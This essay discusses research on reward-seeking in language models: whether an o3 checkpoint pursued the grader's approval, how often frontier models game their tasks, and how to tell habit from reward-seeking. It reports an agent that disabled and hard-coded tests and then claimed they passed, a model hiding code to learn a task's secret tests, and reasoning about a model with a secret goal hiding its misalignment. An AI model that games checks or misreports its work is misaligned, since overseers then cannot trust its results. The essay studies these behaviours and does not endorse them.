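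In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argues that the late checkpoint looks close to a terminal reward-seeker that cares only about its current task. The commenter treats the environment as a kind of honesty test, which a model with a secret long-term plan would pass by following the instruction, because it would be foolish to reveal its misalignment for a trivial reward.

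The reply is that cheating may not have looked costly to the model. It had not yet received safety training, so nothing had taught it to appear well behaved. Even if it understood its situation, it could have reasoned that developers don't rebuild a model because it cheated at guessing which number to print. Suppose a model with a secret goal values keeping that goal at 100 and the reward for following the hint at 1. If *p* is the probability that following the hint leads to retraining that removes the goal, it gains by following the hint as long as

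1 > 100*p*

so *p* only has to be below 1%. The two sides disagree mainly about how high a model would estimate *p* to be.

A model might also have started seeking reward for the sake of a long-term goal, then kept doing it out of habit without needing to think about the goal, so its reasoning wouldn't mention it. The model's actual reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because it is very long and often speculates about what the designers want the model to think they want. The researcher who defends this reply doubts that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough to carry out long tasks. That seems right for the o3 checkpoints, but it is little reassurance about models that can work for many hours.

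### Seeking reward or interpreting the task?

Some critics think researchers doing this kind of work mistake sensible inference for a sinister motive. A language model receives only text, from which it has to infer who wrote it and what they want. If a prompt contains an instruction and a line about scoring, the scoring may well be the better guide to the real task, as it often is in training. The critics also object to the idea that a model should ignore a scenario's designers when the prompt is full of clues about them.

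One critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thinks they do so mainly when a task looks like a graded test. In everyday use, the critic finds models' bad habits more like reflexes. A model may keep using phrases that graders presumably liked, even after correctly explaining why they annoy the user. A system trying to please the user, or even just to seem pleasing, would stop. The critic also finds recent models very helpful in regular discussions of software design, where there is no hidden answer key and the models don't look for one.

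Others report a different experience, particularly with agents that work alone for hours. One user told a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and returned to a message saying that they had. The model had disabled 15 of the tests and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the program. Long, unsupervised tasks with clear measures of success resemble reinforcement learning more than conversations do.

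The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Højmark and colleagues also say that a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others, so a result from coding tests needn't apply to ordinary conversation. In samples of its staff's recent coding conversations and of ChatGPT's responses, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.01% and 0.03% respectively, which suggests that models' output rarely includes such reasoning in normal use.

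But inference about the task can't explain everything. The late checkpoint broke its promise after recalling that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In some versions of the toy environment, the prompt stated plainly that the developers didn't want the model to follow the hint. A model that understands an instruction and still follows the grader has not simply misread the task, even if it does this only when it thinks it is being graded.

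### How common is cheating?

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to test how often models do something unintended that scores well. Most of the settings don't involve writing code. In one, a model has to answer a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The automatic check covers only the answer's format, so a model can pass by making up a summary of an article that doesn't exist. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

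Every leading model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. The researchers also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four cheated more afterwards, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. An increase of 170% would raise a cheating rate of 10% to 27%.

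The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. This suggests that models learn some kinds of cheating from the coding tasks developers train them on. But part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't do a task may not be able to cheat at it.

Cheating remained a problem in at least one newer model. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 report on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Yet the critic who finds recent models helpful for software design uses this one almost every day and can't recall it cheating. The lower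 rates that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found for the Claude models also suggest that developers may be able to make cheating less common. A low rate is less reassuring if the model recognises tests, because a reward-seeker won't cheat when it expects the grader to punish cheating.

A high rate doesn't show that a model seeks reward either. Suppose a coding model edits a test file so that its program passes. It may be repeating a trick that worked in training, or treating the tests as the real assignment, or trying to satisfy the grader. One way to find out is to change what it believes. Suppose it learns that passing the tests no longer affects its score, because an expert will read the program instead:

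| Why the model edited the test file | What it does with the new belief |
|---|---|
| It has a habit of editing tests | It still edits the file |
| It thinks its assignment is to make the tests pass | It still edits the file, unless someone corrects the misunderstanding |
| It wants the grader's approval | It leaves the file alone and writes what it expects the expert to like |

The language model that made detours to collect a useless key in the grid experiments probably had a habit of the first kind. Counting how often a model cheats doesn't separate these cases. It can also miss reward-seekers entirely when the grader is good, because the best way to score highly with a good grader is to do the task properly.

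### A verdict is part of the world

In the theory of reward-maximising agents, the reward usually arrives through the agent's sensors. A language model normally doesn't receive its reward as an input. The late o3 checkpoint had to use what it had learned about graders to predict what a grader would think of its work, so if it had an objective, that objective was not a high reading of a reward signal inside the model.

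Suppose an inspector judges the cleaning robot's work through a separate ceiling camera, and the robot never finds out the result. The floor is 40% dusty, as before. The robot can clean, cover its own lens, or hold a photograph of a spotless floor in front of the ceiling camera.

| Plan | Score by the robot's own camera | Score by the floor | Score by the inspector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
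| Cover its own lens | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fool the ceiling camera | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Each objective favours a different plan. The verdict, like the dust, is a fact about the world, so the robot needs its world model to predict it. An objective that refers to the verdict is therefore model-based in form. But the verdict depends on what the inspector sees, so the robot still has a reason to falsify a sensor, though not its own. It has no reason to blind itself, and clear vision would help it hold the photograph in the right place.

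Højmark and colleagues' experiments compare what the grader wants with what other people want. They don't test whether a model prefers a good sensor reading to a good state of the world. The results also support Yudkowsky's claim only partly. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended on something outside its inputs, and it used fairly sophisticated reasoning to work out what that was, so its behaviour was hardly a shallow function of sensor data. However, the developers had not chosen to make it care about the grader's approval, and Yudkowsky's main worry was that developers can't choose what a model cares about.

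Seeking a good verdict also differs from tampering with the reward. A model that breaks a promise in order to pass its tests still relies on those tests for approval. It might not rewrite the program that calculates its score, even if it could. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, a Claude model altered its own reward function in well under 1% of trials, even after training on a series of tasks that encouraged gaming. Turner counts this as support for his view. The o3 experiments don't contradict him on this point, because the checkpoints never had a choice between earning the grader's approval and changing how the grader works.
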